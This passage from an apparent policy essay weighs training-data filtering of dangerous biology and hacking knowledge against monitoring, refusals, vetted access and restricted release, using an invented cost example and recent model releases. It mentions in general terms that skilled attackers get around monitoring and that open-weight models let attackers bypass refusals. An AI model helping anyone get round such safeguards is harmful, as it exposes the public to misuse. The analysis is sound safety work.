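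Search alone makes the closed model's filter cost more than it saves, since it now prevents 15 million dollars of harm and costs 25 million. The open-weight filter is still worthwhile after losing five sixths of its effect. With $p$ at one in a thousand, to break even it has to stop only 2.8 percent of the attempts that get past other safeguards, compared with 50 percent for the closed model's filter.

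The formula overstates the benefit of filtering in two ways. It treats $m$ and $r$ as independent, but people skilled enough to get around a company's monitoring are probably also good at finding missing facts, so $r$ may be lower among those attackers. It also ignores other models. If an equally capable open-weight model without a filter is available, an attacker can use that one, and $r$ falls close to zero however good the filter is. A filter on the most capable open-weight model is therefore worth much more than the same filter on a model with equally capable unfiltered alternatives.

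$B$ could also be too low, because the people who lose access include those who protect everyone else. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a natural pandemic that would do a trillion dollars of damage during the model's lifetime. If a worse research tool increased that damage by even 0.1 percent, it would add 20 million dollars to the expected loss and nearly double $B$. The filter on the closed model would then cause more harm than it prevented, even against attackers without search, while the filter on the open-weight model would still prevent twice as much harm as it caused.

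### Adoption and other safeguards

One argument for filtering is that developers adopt safeguards that need little compute and barely affect capability. If a filter takes less than 1 percent of training compute and has no visible effect on test scores, a company can use it without falling behind, even when the safety gain is uncertain. OpenAI gave the same reason for trying to reduce InstructGPT's alignment tax.

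But a developer's own costs and benefits differ from society's. In the example, the developer of the open-weight model pays the 5 million dollars for compute and may lose some customers, while other people receive nearly all of the benefit. A company that considers only its own finances might reject a filter that is clearly worthwhile, or accept a useless one because it is cheap. OpenAI's halving of several biology datasets for gpt-oss seems to have done little harm or good. When an effective filter has a real cost, developers may need an agreement or a law that makes all of them pay it, which is Christiano's first response to the tax.

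Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, supports filtering but doesn't think it is enough on its own. Some critics call filtering redundant. They argue that developers need monitoring or reliable refusals anyway, to stop a model from looking up dangerous facts, and that these safeguards make the filter unnecessary.

That argument is fairly strong for closed models with search tools, though it assumes that the other safeguards rarely fail. When they do fail, a filter can still help, particularly if the attacker also needs knowledge that is hard to find online. The argument hardly applies to open-weight models, where attackers can bypass both of the other safeguards.

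Supporters also expect many small safeguards to add up. If five independent measures each stop half of all attempts, about 3 percent get through. Real measures are less independent, since one skilled attacker may defeat several in the same way.

Losses from separate filters also add up. Ten filters that are each equivalent to losing 1 percent of compute are together equivalent to losing 9.6 percent, or about 20 days. Overlapping filters could do more damage than this. A biology filter and a chemistry filter may both remove some biochemistry, and if capability follows the parabola from the optimum argument, losing 20 percent of the biochemistry text does four times as much harm as losing 10 percent. A developer should therefore test all its filters together, because ten separate tests could each show no significant loss.

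### Vetted access

Biologists and security researchers have the best reason to object to filtering, since it removes capabilities that they use and most other people don't need. A developer could accommodate them by pretraining one model on filtered text and making two versions from it. The public version would go straight to post-training, while the other would first train on the removed documents. Only users whose identity and purpose the developer had checked could use the second version.

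The additional training could take fairly little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' two-step filter removed about 1 percent of pretraining documents, so training on them once would add roughly 1 percent to the pretraining compute if they are of average length. Removable modules or adapters could serve the same purpose. Post-training and testing a second model would take further resources.

If vetted access in the invented example restores four fifths of the biologists' 20 million dollars, and the second model and the checks together cost 5 million, $B$ falls from 25 million dollars to 14 million. The closed model's filter prevents 15 million dollars of harm when attackers can search, so it is now worth having by a margin of 1 million dollars.

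Vetting also harms some legitimate users, because a student, an independent security researcher or a small hospital in a poor country will find it harder to prove their purpose than a large university laboratory will. Some dangerous people will still pass the checks, and anyone who steals the full model's weights gets everything the public version lacks.

Companies can also restrict access to a model without filtering its training data. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Filtering out that ability would have denied it to those organisations too, and a filter narrow enough to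 spare ordinary programming might not have removed much of it.

This restriction delayed public access to a model of the same class by about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9. That is far longer than the two-day delay from a 1 percent compute tax, but it was temporary, whereas a filter's gap in knowledge lasts until someone retrains the model. Fable 5 came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). A legitimate user whose request triggers them by mistake gets a worse answer, but Anthropic can adjust the safeguards without retraining the model.

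In the break-even formula, both measures lower $m$, the share of attempts that other safeguards miss, and so reduce how much safety a filter could add. They work only while the developer controls the weights. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw access or send a risky request to a weaker model, and any limit on what the model knows has to be in place before release.
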